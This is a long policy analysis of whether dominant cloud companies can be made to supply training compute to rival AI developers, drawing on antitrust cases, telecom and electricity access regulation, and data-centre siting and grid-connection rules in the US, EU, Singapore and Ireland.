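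When every cloud is full, the developer has no alternative, but it is hard to say which company controls the essential facility. St. Louis had only one set of terminals and Elbow Lake only one power line, whereas several cloud companies could host the training run, so each can argue that the developer does not need its capacity in particular. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that cloud infrastructure could qualify as essential because most businesses cannot afford to duplicate it. This argument fits the American test, which asks what is practical or reasonable for a competitor. It fits *Bronner* less well, because SpaceX has shown that a large enough AI company can build its own infrastructure.

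The developer's best argument in an American court is that the cloud company already sells the same service to the public, whereas Verizon did not sell the parts of its network to anybody until Congress required it. If the cloud company turns down an offer at its own list price, its conduct looks more like *Aspen Skiing*. In the earlier calculation, it gave up a $278 million margin on the sale to gain $400 million in its AI business, which is the kind of sacrifice that counted against the ski company. In a shortage, it can sell the hours to another customer and sacrifice nothing, so the developer loses this evidence when refusal is most profitable. A new customer also lacks the years of cooperation that the Aspen companies had.

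### Whether a full data centre is a defence

A cloud company with no spare chips probably has a good defence. In *MCI*, the Seventh Circuit cited an earlier case in which the owners of a market building could turn away an applicant because they lacked space or because the applicant's finances were unsound. The court also noted that MCI was not asking AT&T to abandon its own facilities. The electricity statute discussed in *Otter Tail* barred the regulator from forcing a utility to enlarge its generating plant, or to supply a newcomer when that would impair service to existing customers.

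The reason the data centre is full also matters, because the cloud company decides what runs there. No court seems to have ruled on this for AI chips, so the assessments below are inferences from the older cases.

| Why the chips are unavailable | Likely strength of the defence |
|---|---|
| Another customer is training on them | Strong |
| The cloud company has not built them yet | Strong |
| The cloud company is training its own model on them | Fairly strong until the run ends, weaker afterwards |
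| The cloud company keeps them idle for a future model | Weak |
| A partner's contract forbids the cloud company to serve the partner's rivals | Weak |

The last row follows *Otter Tail* closely. The utility pointed to contracts that barred it from carrying power to towns it had once served, and the courts treated those contracts as an illegal division of territory. An ordinary contract that reserves chips for a customer is different, even if it leaves none for anyone else. A cloud company that expects a request from a rival could therefore sign such contracts first to justify refusing. It could also refuse because of the developer's finances, since a one-year reservation might require a deposit of about $550 million.

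### Whether the 2025 judgment covers a cloud

Hyperscalers built their public clouds to rent to other companies, so the Android Auto judgment seems to cover them. *Zugang zur Plattform eines beherrschenden Unternehmens* (Wingerter, 2025) quotes wording that covers any platform its owner did not develop exclusively for its own activities. This probably includes a cluster that a cloud company uses for both customers and its own models. A supercomputer built only for internal use would still come under *Bronner*. One built for a single outside partner, such as the one Microsoft built for OpenAI, is harder to classify.

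Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues (2025) conclude in *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* that a dominant company is likely to break the law if it opens an asset to third parties and later hinders access for particular ones. On this reading, a dominant cloud company that rents chips to banks and drug makers but not to a competing AI developer would risk breaking the law. Having to do special work for the developer would not be a complete defence. According to McDermott's *Game-Changing Ruling in Google Antitrust Battle*, the Court's adviser, Advocate General Medina, considered that having to develop a new template was not in itself a justification for refusing access.

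But Google could write one template for every charging app, whereas only one customer can use a given chip-hour. If the judgment applied to compute in the same way, a dominant cloud company with free capacity would need a good reason to refuse the developer. It is much less clear that a company with no free capacity would have to displace another customer or build more. The judgment also doesn't make it easier for the developer to prove dominance.

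### The argument for forcing supply

The policy case for making the cloud company supply its rival depends on four premises:

1. The refusal harms competition as well as the developer.
2. Companies will keep building data centres if courts can make them supply rivals.
3. A court can set the terms of supply and enforce them.
4. The order will come while the developer can still use it.

The objection to the first premise is that customers may hardly notice if one developer disappears, because most can go elsewhere, as in the earlier example. But a refusal to supply can break EU law even if the rival survives. Italy's highest administrative court upheld the finding against Google in October 2025, although Enel and some competitors had stayed in the market. Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal Has Confirmed the AGCM's Decision* reports that the court gave weight to the timing,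 because Google had shut JuicePass out while sales of electric vehicles were growing fast and Enel needed to build a user base. A new AI developer could also be shut out while its market is growing fast and it needs to build a user base.

The second premise is the most disputed. In *Trinko*, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that forced sharing may discourage both the monopolist and its rivals from investing. In a 2008 report on single-firm conduct, which it withdrew the following year, the U.S. Department of Justice made a similar point and added that other companies may invest less if they expect to have to share what they create. Specialist AI clouds would have reason to worry, because they would lose customers if a court ordered a hyperscaler to supply compute cheaply. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not think that investment incentives justified the stricter test for a platform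 built for others to use, whose owner can expect payment.

Which side is right depends largely on the price of forced supply. In the earlier example, the cloud company gains $400 million by refusing. If a court makes it supply at $2.50 per chip-hour, it earns $278 million instead, which is $122 million less, a difference equal to 14% of what the developer pays. If the court sets the price at cost, the company is $400 million worse off. Forced supply at a market price would probably discourage little investment, but forced supply at cost could discourage a good deal.

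That makes the third premise more important, and the objection is strong there. According to *Trinko*, enforced sharing requires courts to act as "central planners", a role for which they are ill suited. A court could avoid calculating a price by ordering the cloud company to charge the developer what it charges others. But large customers negotiate in private, and even the known prices for one H100 differ by more than a factor of two.

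The cloud company could also quote a very high price instead of refusing. American law gives the developer little protection against this. In a 2009 case that *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* discusses, internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices while selling its own service cheaply. The Supreme Court held that AT&T had no duty to deal with them, so it did not have to offer them terms that let them compete.

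Even at a fair price, the seller can provide slow links between chips, deliver late or maintain the equipment poorly. A judge would need technical help to tell sabotage from ordinary faults. The Supreme Court avoided most of these problems in *Otter Tail* by sending disputes over terms to the electricity regulator, but the United States has no regulator that sets terms for cloud compute.

### Lawsuits that take years and runs that take months

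The fourth premise, that an order will arrive in time, has the worst record.

| Case | Start | Ruling | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminal Railroad* | Complaint, November 1905 | April 1912 | 6 years 5 months |
| *Otter Tail* | Lawsuit, 1969 | 1973 | About 4 years |
| *MCI* | Request for an injunction, November 1973 | 1983 | About 9 years |
| *Trinko* | Lawsuit, 2000 | January 2004 | Nearly 4 years |
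| Android Auto | Italian investigation, May 2019 | October 2025 | 6 years 5 months |

Digital Policy Alert's *CJEU issued ruling in investigation into Google for abuse of dominance* gives the start of the Italian investigation, and the docket number in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *United States v. Otter Tail Power Co* (1971) indicates the year of that lawsuit. The independent developer could finish about 16 of its 145-day runs back to back in the time the Android Auto case took. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, a run that matched the frontier at the start of a four-year case would use only 1/625 as much compute as a frontier run at the end.

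Disputes can also continue after the ruling. *Terminal Railroad* returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1924. Otter Tail was still contesting its transmission rates before the Eighth Circuit in 1976, in *Otter Tail Power Company v. Federal Power Commission*.

A court can issue a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, much sooner than a final judgment. MCI asked for one in November 1973 to require AT&T to connect MCI to its network, and the court granted it before the end of the year. An appeals court overturned the injunction in 1974, and AT&T immediately dismantled the connections. Eight days after the appeal ruling, the telephone regulator decided that MCI had been entitled to them. An AI developer that lost a court-ordered cluster in the same way, halfway through a training run, could save the partly trained model but would need another cluster to continue.

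Damages can have some value even if they arrive years later, though the developer would have to stay in business long enough to collect them. A successful American plaintiff can recover three times its loss, which may deter a cloud company from refusing to supply a developer. The deterrent is weak if the cloud company expects to win, as it reasonably might after *Trinko*.

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance to case-by-case enforcement, which they argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* allows abuses to continue for years and needs a separate case against each offender. Private lawsuits may not solve this, because AI companies depend on one another for chips, cloud services and models and may hesitate to sue a supplier. Narechania and Sitaraman also think agencies are better than courts at gathering technical evidence and revising rules.

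In *Trinko*, regulators acted quickly because the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and Verizon's contracts already set out what it owed its rivals. Those rivals complained to the federal and New York regulators in late 1999. By the end of March 2000, Verizon had agreed to pay $3 million to the Treasury and owed $10 million to competitors, and by July both regulators had lifted their extra monitoring.

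Regulators of compute would need a similar statute, and its drafters would have to decide what customers pay and who gets priority when there are not enough chips. The statute might also keep developers from winning access in court, because under *Trinko* a judge is unlikely to impose a duty to share where an agency can already do so effectively. A developer would probably lose little, since its claim in an American court is already weak.

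## What access and price regulation did in telephone and electricity networks

Legislators and regulators have long set prices and priorities for telephone lines and electricity grids, with mixed results. They have split up companies, made them rent out parts of their networks, put neutral operators in charge, and banned discrimination between customers.

### Splitting the owner from its rivals

The break-up of AT&T was the largest experiment with structural separation. In the 1970s its Bell System had more than 85% of local telephone service in the United States, 85% of long-distance service and 82% of telephone equipment. Makers of competing equipment depended on Bell's local networks, as MCI did. The Department of Justice sued in 1974, AT&T settled in January 1982, and on 1 January 1984 its local companies were split off into seven independent regional companies. The settlement required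 the regional companies to give every long-distance company equal access and barred them from making equipment. They kept their local monopolies but no longer shared an owner with the long-distance and equipment businesses they had favoured.

The share of equipment that the local telephone companies bought from AT&T's manufacturing arm fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, as Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) report in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*. To measure the effect on invention, they compared patents in technologies where Bell had been active with patents in similar technologies where it had not. After the settlement, US inventors filed 19% more telecommunications patents a year than the comparison group implied (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%). Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, but its number of top inventions did not fall. Research spending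 in the industry also rose, which suggests that the additional patents reflected more invention, although companies sometimes patent more without inventing more.

The Bell break-up is good evidence that separation can help where milder rules have failed, because regulators had already spent decades trying to make Bell treat its rivals fairly, but it is only one case. Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar increase, of about 15%, in oil patents after the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, but there are few other break-ups to study.

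The separation did not last. For twelve years a federal judge decided what the regional companies could sell, until the Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the settlement and let them sell long-distance service once they had opened their local networks to competitors. In 2005 one of them, SBC, bought AT&T.

Britain tried a weaker remedy than a full break-up. In 2005 BT, the former state monopoly, promised the communications regulator Ofcom that it would run its local network as a separate division, Openreach, which would serve BT's competitors and BT's own retail arm alike. *Unbundling the incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2014) judged this a success and noted that no company had complained of discrimination since. That judgment now looks too generous, because in 2016 Ofcom concluded that BT could still favour its retail arm when it decided where Openreach would invest. The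 following year Ofcom fined BT £42 million for underpaying compensation to competitors whose business lines it had installed late, and BT agreed to turn Openreach into a legally distinct company, which it still owns. Unlike a full break-up, separating a division within the same group leaves the owner with a reason to discriminate, so someone has to keep watching for it.

### Renting out parts of the network

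Unbundling requires a network owner to rent parts of its network to competitors but does not break up the company. Under the 1996 Act, American local telephone companies had to lease their lines, switches and other elements at prices based on cost. A competitor could lease everything from the exchange to the household and offer telephone service without building anything. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, removed these duties from new broadband networks in 2003 and cut them back for ordinary telephone lines in 2004. AT&T, by then mainly a long-distance company, stopped seeking new household customers that summer.

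The European Union took the opposite course with a 2000 regulation that required the former monopolies to rent out the local loop, the copper wire between a telephone exchange and a building. In Britain, a competitor could buy "bitstream" access, where BT still ran the connection and the competitor sold it under its own brand. Or it could choose full unbundling, where it installed its own equipment in the exchange, at roughly £100,000 per exchange, and took control of the line. It could then offer a faster service than BT did.

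In compute, a developer that rents bare chips and brings its own software resembles a telephone competitor with its own equipment in the exchange, since it can do something the owner does not. A developer that resells the cloud company's finished model under its own name is closer to a competitor that buys bitstream access.

### Three ways to price access

Suppose a chip-hour costs a cloud company $1.50 to supply, including a normal return on its investment, and earns the company another $1.00 when it uses the chip-hour in its own model business. (These figures are hypothetical and simpler than the ones in the earlier foreclosure example.) A cost-based access price is $1.50. The efficient component pricing rule, which the economists Robert Willig and William Baumol developed, adds the profit the owner gives up:

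access price = cost of supplying the input + profit the owner loses by supplying it

That makes $2.50. The table compares the two prices for developers that would take in different amounts per chip-hour.

| | Cost-based price, $1.50 | Efficient component price, $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's profit on each chip-hour it sells | $0 | $1.00 |
| Profit of a developer that takes in $2.80 | $1.30 | $0.30 |
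| Profit of a developer that takes in $2.00 | $0.50 | −$0.50, so it stays out |
| The independent developer's bill for 347 million chip-hours | $520 million | $870 million |

The case for a price of $2.50 per chip-hour is that only developers that make better use of the chip than its owner will pay it. The owner takes in $2.50 from each chip-hour, so selling one to a developer that takes in $2.00 seems to waste $0.50. The owner also earns the same profit whether it sells or not, which removes one motive for refusing.

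The objection to the rule is that the owner's $1.00 may be monopoly profit. The second developer may take in only $2.00 because it charges its customers less for an equally good model. Its entry would then waste nothing and save those customers money, but the rule would keep it out and preserve the owner's margin. The FCC rejected the rule in 1996 for roughly this reason.

The difference between the two prices depends on whether the chips are busy. If they would otherwise sit idle, the owner gives up nothing and both methods give $1.50. If every two chip-hours sold displace one from the owner's own business, the second method gives $2.00. In a shortage where another customer would pay $3.00, it gives $3.00, the market price. A developer with a legal right to compute at that price could not be refused, but would save no money.

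A cost-based price creates a different problem, because it removes the seller's profit on compute but not its profit on models. William Baxter, who ran the government's case against AT&T, believed that this kind of regulation gives a company reasons to monopolise that an unregulated company does not have. In the earlier foreclosure example, the seller's only loss from refusing the independent developer was its margin on compute, and capping the price at cost removes that margin. A regulator that sets a low price therefore also needs to impose an enforceable duty to serve on the seller.

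The effect on investment depends on who bears the risk. *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller 2012) explains that an owner that must share its network at cost carries the whole risk of building, while its competitors can wait to see whether demand appears and rent only if it does. For example, a new cluster might have an even chance of strong demand, when a chip-hour would sell for $2.50, and weak demand, when it would sell for $0.90.

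- Without a cap, the owner expects ($2.50 + $0.90) ÷ 2 = $1.70 per chip-hour. That exceeds the $1.50 cost, so it builds.
- With a cap of $1.50 on every sale, it expects ($1.50 + $0.90) ÷ 2 = $1.20, and it doesn't build.
- The lowest cap at which it would build is $2.10, because ($2.10 + $0.90) ÷ 2 = $1.50.

A price cap set at average cost is too low whenever the owner can lose money in a bad year and cannot make it back in a good one. The regulator can fix this by adding a risk premium, but it then has to estimate how likely demand for AI chips is to be weak, and investors disagree about that.

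American regulators measured cost as total element long-run incremental cost, or TELRIC. The regulator estimates what an efficient company would spend today to provide the same element with the best available technology, keeping only the existing locations of the exchanges, regardless of what the telephone company actually spent. It spreads that sum over the equipment's working life, adds a return on capital, running costs and a share of overheads, and divides by the number of units. State regulators did the calculations, and the Supreme Court upheld the method in 2002. Grajek and Röller note that the details varied by country in Europe, but the general principle was to let owners recover their costs with a reasonable return on the capital employed.

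TELRIC ignores past spending so that customers do not pay for old mistakes or obsolete equipment. For AI chips, this could leave owners unable to recover their costs. Suppose $1.14 of the $1.50 is the cost of the chip (the four-year figure worked out earlier for an H100) and $0.36 is everything else. If a new chip does the same work at half the price after two years, the TELRIC price falls to $0.57 + $0.36 = $0.93. Over four years the owner averages about $1.22 per chip-hour and recovers 81% of its costs. To break even (ignoring interest), it would have to charge $2.07 for the first two years. TELRIC allows in principle for expected falls in value, but to set a fair price for this chip, a regulator would have to guess how much the next generation will reduce its value.

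### What unbundling did in Europe

The best data on unbundling come from Britain. Nardotto and colleagues used Ofcom's quarterly figures for broadband subscribers at every BT exchange from the end of 2005 to the end of 2009, along with about a million speed tests from 2009. Over those four years, the share of exchanges with at least one unbundling competitor rose from 12% to 36%. These were the large exchanges, so by the end of 2009 competitors could reach about 85% of telephone lines. Unbundlers' share of broadband subscribers grew from 2% to 38%. Most of that gain came from bitstream's share, and BT's retail share hardly changed.

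Competitors went to the most profitable places first, so a simple comparison of exchanges would be misleading. The study therefore followed each exchange over time and compared its changes with those at other exchanges. At the start of the period, unbundling raised the share of lines with broadband by about 2.5 percentage points, but the effect then shrank and turned negative. A separate method, which used exchange size and distance from the main network to correct for where competitors chose to enter, gave an increase of 1.7 points at the end of 2007 and a decrease of 4.2 points at the end of 2009. Unbundling seems to have led people to get broadband sooner, but not to have increased the number who eventually got it.

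Unbundling did more for quality. Customers of unbundling competitors had connections about 19% faster than BT's, after allowing for distance from the exchange and time of day, while bitstream customers had slower connections than BT's. BT did not speed up its own service where competitors had arrived. Cable, a separate network that never had to share its lines with competitors, was about 76% faster than BT. It also raised broadband take-up by roughly two percentage points, and this effect did not fade.

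The study has no price data, so it cannot be used to measure the full effect on customers. A research chair sponsored by Orange provided part of its funding. Orange's British business was one of the unbundling competitors, but such a sponsor would not have wanted the unflattering result on take-up.

Grajek and Röller studied investment and found a much less favourable result. They followed more than 70 telephone operators in 20 EU countries for ten years and scored each country's access rules on an index from zero to one. They estimated that a half-point increase, about what the older member states went through between 1997 and 2002, left the former monopolies with 47% less infrastructure in the long run than they would otherwise have had. Competitors built more as a group, though less individually, and the additional infrastructure was too small to offset this loss. The estimated net loss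 was €16.4 billion, or almost 23% of the infrastructure stock.

There are reasons to be cautious about those numbers. Grajek and Röller found no significant effect of regulation on investment in a plain comparison. The effect appeared only after they corrected for the possibility that regulators respond to investment, using neighbouring countries' rules and the politics of each government. If either affects telephone investment other than through regulation, the estimate is biased. It also rests on 110 observations, each of one country in one year. Nardotto and colleagues object that national totals obscure decisions that companies make town by town. Grajek and Röller disclosed when they presented the work that Deutsche Telekom, a former monopoly with an interest in the result, had initiated and supported it.

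The direction of the effect is still believable. The two studies are compatible, because competitors with their own equipment can improve a service while the owner of the wires spends less on them. Neither study shows whether customers were better off overall, and Grajek and Röller say theirs cannot be used to judge this.

The study also found that regulators granted easier access where the former monopoly had built more, which deserves more attention than the headline figure. This makes sense once the network is built, because customers want low prices, but a company that expects it will build less. A hyperscaler deciding whether to build a $4 billion cluster would want to know the access price four years from now, and a regulator may find it hard to make a promise that its successors will keep.

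### A neutral operator for the grid

Like the towns in *Otter Tail*, independent electricity generators depended on transmission lines owned by a competing utility, which could hurt them without openly refusing service. In April 1996 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) issued Order 888, which required utilities to carry anyone's power under a published standard tariff and to apply the same tariff to their own wholesale trades. A companion order set rules of conduct for the utilities' staff and created a shared information system that let outsiders see how much capacity was available on the lines. FERC said it aimed to remove obstacles to competition and bring consumers cheaper power. Utilities could seek compensation for past investments that the new competition made unprofitable.

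Under the tariff, generators no longer had to bring a separate case to the regulator for each request, but the utilities still ran the lines. Three years later, FERC found that utilities were still denying competitors equal access, according to Power Magazine. It responded with Order 2000, *Regional Transmission Organizations* (1999), which encouraged utilities to keep ownership of their lines but hand control to a regional operator with no financial stake in power sales. FindLaw's *FERC Proposals and Orders on Standard Market Design and Regional Transmission Organizations* lists the four characteristics an operator had to have: independence, a suitable region, authority over operations and responsibility for short-term reliability. FERC did not require utilities to join, and those in large parts of the country never have.

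Where utilities did join, the way they chose which power stations to run changed overnight. Before that, each utility had ranked its own stations by engineers' estimates of their cost and arranged trades with its neighbours one at a time. The new operator ran a regional auction in which generators offered power at a price, and it accepted the cheapest power the lines could carry. It used a more expensive station only where the lines to a cheaper one were full, so the difference in price between two places measured the cost of the bottleneck.

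*Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (Cicala, 2022) measured the effect of switching to the auctions, using hourly data on demand, output and costs for 98 local control areas from 1999 to 2012. Groups of areas switched on 15 separate dates, so Cicala could compare each group with areas that had not switched. Production costs fell by about 5%. Areas traded 25% more electricity with one another, and the cost of running expensive stations while cheaper ones stood idle fell by 16%. The study measured only how well the markets used existing power stations, not whether companies built the right new ones.

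Lower production costs do not guarantee lower bills. MacKay and Mercadal (2022), in *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices*, used detailed data on electricity transactions and found that sellers' markups rose by more than their costs fell. Consumers paid more, mainly because of market power among wholesale sellers. The conclusion MacKay and Mercadal draw is that such markets need careful design and monitoring. The economist Jim Bushnell has questioned the broader claim that restructuring raised prices. Without California, where many things have made power expensive, he finds that price increases in the other restructured states look much like those elsewhere, according to Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?*

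Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up two reforms. The federal government changed who ran the lines, and some states separately stopped setting power prices according to utilities' costs. Cicala notes that more than half of the areas that adopted the auctions kept traditional price regulation for consumers. The evidence for a neutral operator is therefore fairly good, while the case for deregulating prices is much weaker. Fair access to the wires does little for buyers if only a few companies sell power, and fair access to a compute market would likewise do little if only three or four companies sell large clusters.

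### Neutrality rules for broadband

The lightest instrument bans unequal treatment without regulating ownership or prices. The FCC's 2015 rules barred American broadband companies from blocking lawful websites, slowing them down, or giving some priority in return for payment. Companies could still reasonably manage congestion. To impose the rules, the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service, the legal category that carries a telephone company's duties to the public. It chose not to apply the parts of the statute that would have meant unbundling or price control.

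The rules depended on this classification, which the FCC reversed in 2017, under a new administration, and restored in 2024. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rules down. It held that broadband is an "information service" under the statute, so the FCC could not treat the companies as common carriers. A year earlier the court would probably have deferred to the agency's reading of an ambiguous law, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. California still has its own net neutrality law.

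The federal rules applied for only about three years, from mid-2015 to mid-2018, so it is hard to say what they achieved. Broadband companies neither collapsed under the rules nor began blocking websites in large numbers after the repeal. Supporters can attribute the lack of widespread blocking to the threat of new rules and state laws, while opponents can take it as proof that the rules were unnecessary. It is clearer that an American agency applying a neutrality rule to cloud compute under an old statute would invite the same legal challenge, so the rule would need a new law that names the service.

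A neutrality rule is also easier to define for broadband than for compute. A network carries millions of small packets of data, and treating them alike delays any one of them by a few milliseconds. When two developers want the same cluster, a rule that only requires the cloud company to treat similar customers alike does not determine which developer goes first.

### Conditions for success, tested on AI chips

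Regulation did best where the technology changed slowly. BT's copper lines and its 5,587 exchanges had been in place for decades, so a regulator could spend two years setting a price and still be pricing the same thing. The FCC dropped unbundling first for new broadband networks, where it was most worried about discouraging investment. AI chips change too quickly for price regulation to work as well. Nvidia has replaced its leading chip family roughly every two years, and the price of renting an H100 rose by more than a third over the winter of 2025–26. A cost study finished that autumn would have been out of date by spring, and TELRIC would have led a regulator to expect prices to fall rather than rise.

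Narechania and Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that the industry is nevertheless stable enough to regulate, because its basic structure changes much more slowly than its products. They are probably right about the largest cloud companies, which have been the same three for years. That stability supports rules about ownership and equal treatment, which do not need updating with each new chip, but it does not help a regulator that has to set prices.

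The telephone and electricity rules also applied to monopolies or something close to them. Most British homes had one telephone line and at most one cable network, and a generator in a utility's territory had one set of wires. Frontier compute has several possible sellers. In *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, a follow-up to their first paper with the same sponsors, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) want authorities to see whether new competitors can challenge the large clouds before intervening. The British evidence gives this view some support, because a second network benefited customers more than shared use of the first, and continued to do so. By the same reasoning, helping another specialist AI cloud to open might benefit customers more than making a hyperscaler share its infrastructure. The argument is weaker in a shortage, when every seller may be at full capacity.

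A regulator must also be able to tell whether the owner is delivering what it owes. A telephone line either works or it doesn't, and electricity is metered the same way for everyone. Compute is harder to check because the value of a chip-hour for training depends on the links between chips, which the price list may not show. A regulator could still measure delivery dates, failure rates, link speeds and the order in which the seller filled requests, all of which cloud companies have to track anyway, and compare them with what the seller's own AI business receives. It would be harder to decide whether a bespoke cluster for a partner and a standard one for an outsider count as the same service, and a seller that wanted to discriminate would probably do so through such differences.

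All of these regimes needed continuing supervision. Ofcom collected line counts for each exchange every quarter, and FERC discovered that Order 888 had not worked by continuing to monitor the results. Even so, both regulators needed more than one attempt. A new American agency for cloud compute could hire engineers and demand data, but it would take years to learn the business, and several generations of chips would be replaced in that time. It would also need legal powers that do not change with each administration, which the FCC lacked.

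The telephone cases hardly tested access regulation under shortage. The copper wire into a house is useful only to that house, so when a competitor rents it, BT loses a customer but no one loses service. When the market for chips is full, chips for one customer have to come from another. Electricity is the better precedent here, because transmission lines fill up and regional operators use bids to decide who gets to use them.

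An auction of large clusters would show what compute is worth and make favouritism harder to hide. An independent developer might still not get chips, because the highest bidder might well be the AI business of the cloud company that owns them. When that business bids for its parent's chips, the money stays in the group, so the group's real cost is the outside offer it turns down. If keeping a competitor's model off the market is worth more than that offer, the cloud company can outbid the developer and still gain. A neutral auctioneer cannot prevent this unless it also limits what the owner may buy.

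## How data centres and their grid connections have been regulated

Governments have intervened in the data centre industry mainly when operators merged or when new sites needed land and electricity. They have seldom told operators which tenants to accept or what to charge them. Decisions about mergers and new sites still affect who can get training compute, because sites with enough power for a frontier cluster are scarce.

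### Mergers and neutral buildings

Many data centres sell colocation, in which the operator provides space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. In 2015 the American operator Equinix agreed to buy its British rival TelecityGroup for about $3.6 billion. The European Commission (2015) approved the purchase on condition that Equinix sell data centres in Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt. According to PYMNTS's *EU*, the Commission had examined colocation within each metropolitan area and found that the two companies often competed for the same contracts there. The merger therefore threatened to raise prices.

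Equinix chose eight sites to sell, five of them in London, and announced their sale to Digital Realty for $874.4 million (Equinix, 2016). The Commission approved the buyer a month later in *Case M.7678* (2016). According to Data Center Dynamics' *Equinix closes Telecity acquisition*, the Telecity sites for sale in London tended to be older, and Equinix kept the best. The London sites made up about 6% of the city's colocation market, or 12% of its retail colocation market, which serves smaller tenants.

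The sale preserved tenants' choice of landlords without rent regulation. Merger control can do less about frontier compute, because the hyperscalers add most of their capacity by building data centres, which leaves merger authorities with no deal to review.

Equinix's buildings are also carrier-neutral, meaning tenants can choose among the telecommunications networks (carriers) that connect there. This neutrality arose commercially. In the 1990s, internet companies often exchanged traffic in buildings run by a single carrier, which had a reason to favour its own lines. Equinix's founders started the company in 1998 to offer buildings that no carrier owned. It earns money from rent and from cables between tenants, so it gains when another network moves in. Each new network also makes the building more useful to the other tenants.

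Compute providers face little of that commercial pressure. A training cluster usually has one tenant at a time, who gains little from having other developers nearby. A hyperscaler with its own models is more like the old carriers than like Equinix. The specialist AI clouds are closer to neutral, but they can still lease a whole site to one large customer, just as Equinix can still turn a tenant away.

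### Rationing in Singapore and Ireland

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of concerns about how much land and electricity they used. In 2020, they used about 7% of the country's electricity. Singapore began accepting applications again in 2022, with companies competing for a small amount of power. Applicants had to show that cooling and other overheads would add no more than 30% to the electricity their computers used. Two government agencies then judged what each project would contribute to the economy and to Singapore's position as a digital hub.

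More than 20 companies and consortia applied. In July 2023 the agencies awarded about 80 megawatts (MW) in total to Microsoft, Equinix, the Chinese operator GDS, and a consortium of the Australian operator AirTrunk and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. They opened a second call in December 2025, for at least 200 MW.

The independent developer's 100,000 chips would draw about 200 MW, based on SemiAnalysis's figure of two kilowatts per chip for newer models. That is more than twice what the four winners received together. This kind of contest discourages speculative requests because officials can examine the applicants, but it favours companies with a track record. Microsoft and ByteDance both make AI models, although this was not one of the criteria.

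Ireland has regulated data centres through grid connection rules. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity consumption rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid companies to assess each application by whether the local grid had spare capacity, whether the site would provide its own generation or storage, and whether it could cut consumption on request. The grid operator, EirGrid, then effectively closed the Dublin area to new data centres until about 2028.

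A December 2025 policy allowed new data centres to connect to the grid again, but they must match their demand with generation or storage on or near the site and eventually meet 80% of their annual demand from additional Irish renewable power. An independent developer would have to arrange the equivalent of a medium-sized power station before it could train a model. Companies that had connected in Dublin before 2021 kept their connections, which presumably became more valuable.

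### Building beside a power plant

Some American data centre companies have tried to avoid waiting for a grid connection by building next to a power plant, an arrangement called co-location. Amazon bought a site beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In November 2024 the federal electricity regulator, FERC, rejected an agreement that would have raised the data centre's direct supply from 300 MW to 480 MW. Two utilities had objected that the data centre would rely on the grid while other customers paid for it. Amazon later agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from the plant's owner through the grid instead.

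The plant lies in the territory of PJM, the largest American grid operator, which serves Chicago and much of the East Coast. PJM's rules did not specify how much grid service a co-located data centre had to buy, so different transmission owners treated developers differently, according to Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer four options:

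- full grid service for all of the data centre's demand
- interruptible service until the upgrades needed for full service are finished
- a fixed reservation, above which PJM has no obligation to supply power
- service as needed, with no supply when the grid is full

Co-located customers must pay for certain services that keep the grid stable, whichever option they choose, according to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*. To protect other customers from losing power plants they already depended on, FERC also barred existing plants from withdrawing capacity from the grid until the necessary upgrades are working, and required the plants' owners to pay for those upgrades, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*.

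In June 2026 FERC also restricted how far customers in PJM could reduce their grid charges by subtracting demand served by generators on their own site. National Law Review reports that FERC accepted a 50 MW threshold because unlimited subtraction moved costs to others and threatened the adequacy of supply. The orders make the rules for co-location clearer but reduce its savings. Co-location still suits companies that can contract for much of a power plant's output, which few independent developers can do.

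### New rules for large customers

Most data centres get their power from the grid. In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national rules for connecting customers above 20 MW. FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* lists the questions, including whether these customers should pay the full cost of grid upgrades and whether flexible customers could have their connection studies done in 60 days. In June 2026 FERC instead ordered six regional grid operators to defend their rules or propose new ones. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) compares this approach with earlier proceedings that produced reasonable terms while limiting lawsuits.

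PJM forecasts that peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts (GW) between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of that, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). In July 2026 its auction for future generating capacity fell 6,831 megawatts short. PJM wanted new large customers to bring new generation or risk losing power first in an emergency. FERC rejected this on 9 October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (2026). State regulators may still decide that data centres lose power before homes and hospitals, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*.

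FERC has also suspended PJM's plan to buy the missing capacity until at least February 2027 because of doubts about who would pay. PJM proposed to divide the cost among local areas, but its measure of their growth might miss new data centres that its baseline forecast already included, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*. Customers elsewhere could then have to pay for capacity that those data centres need.

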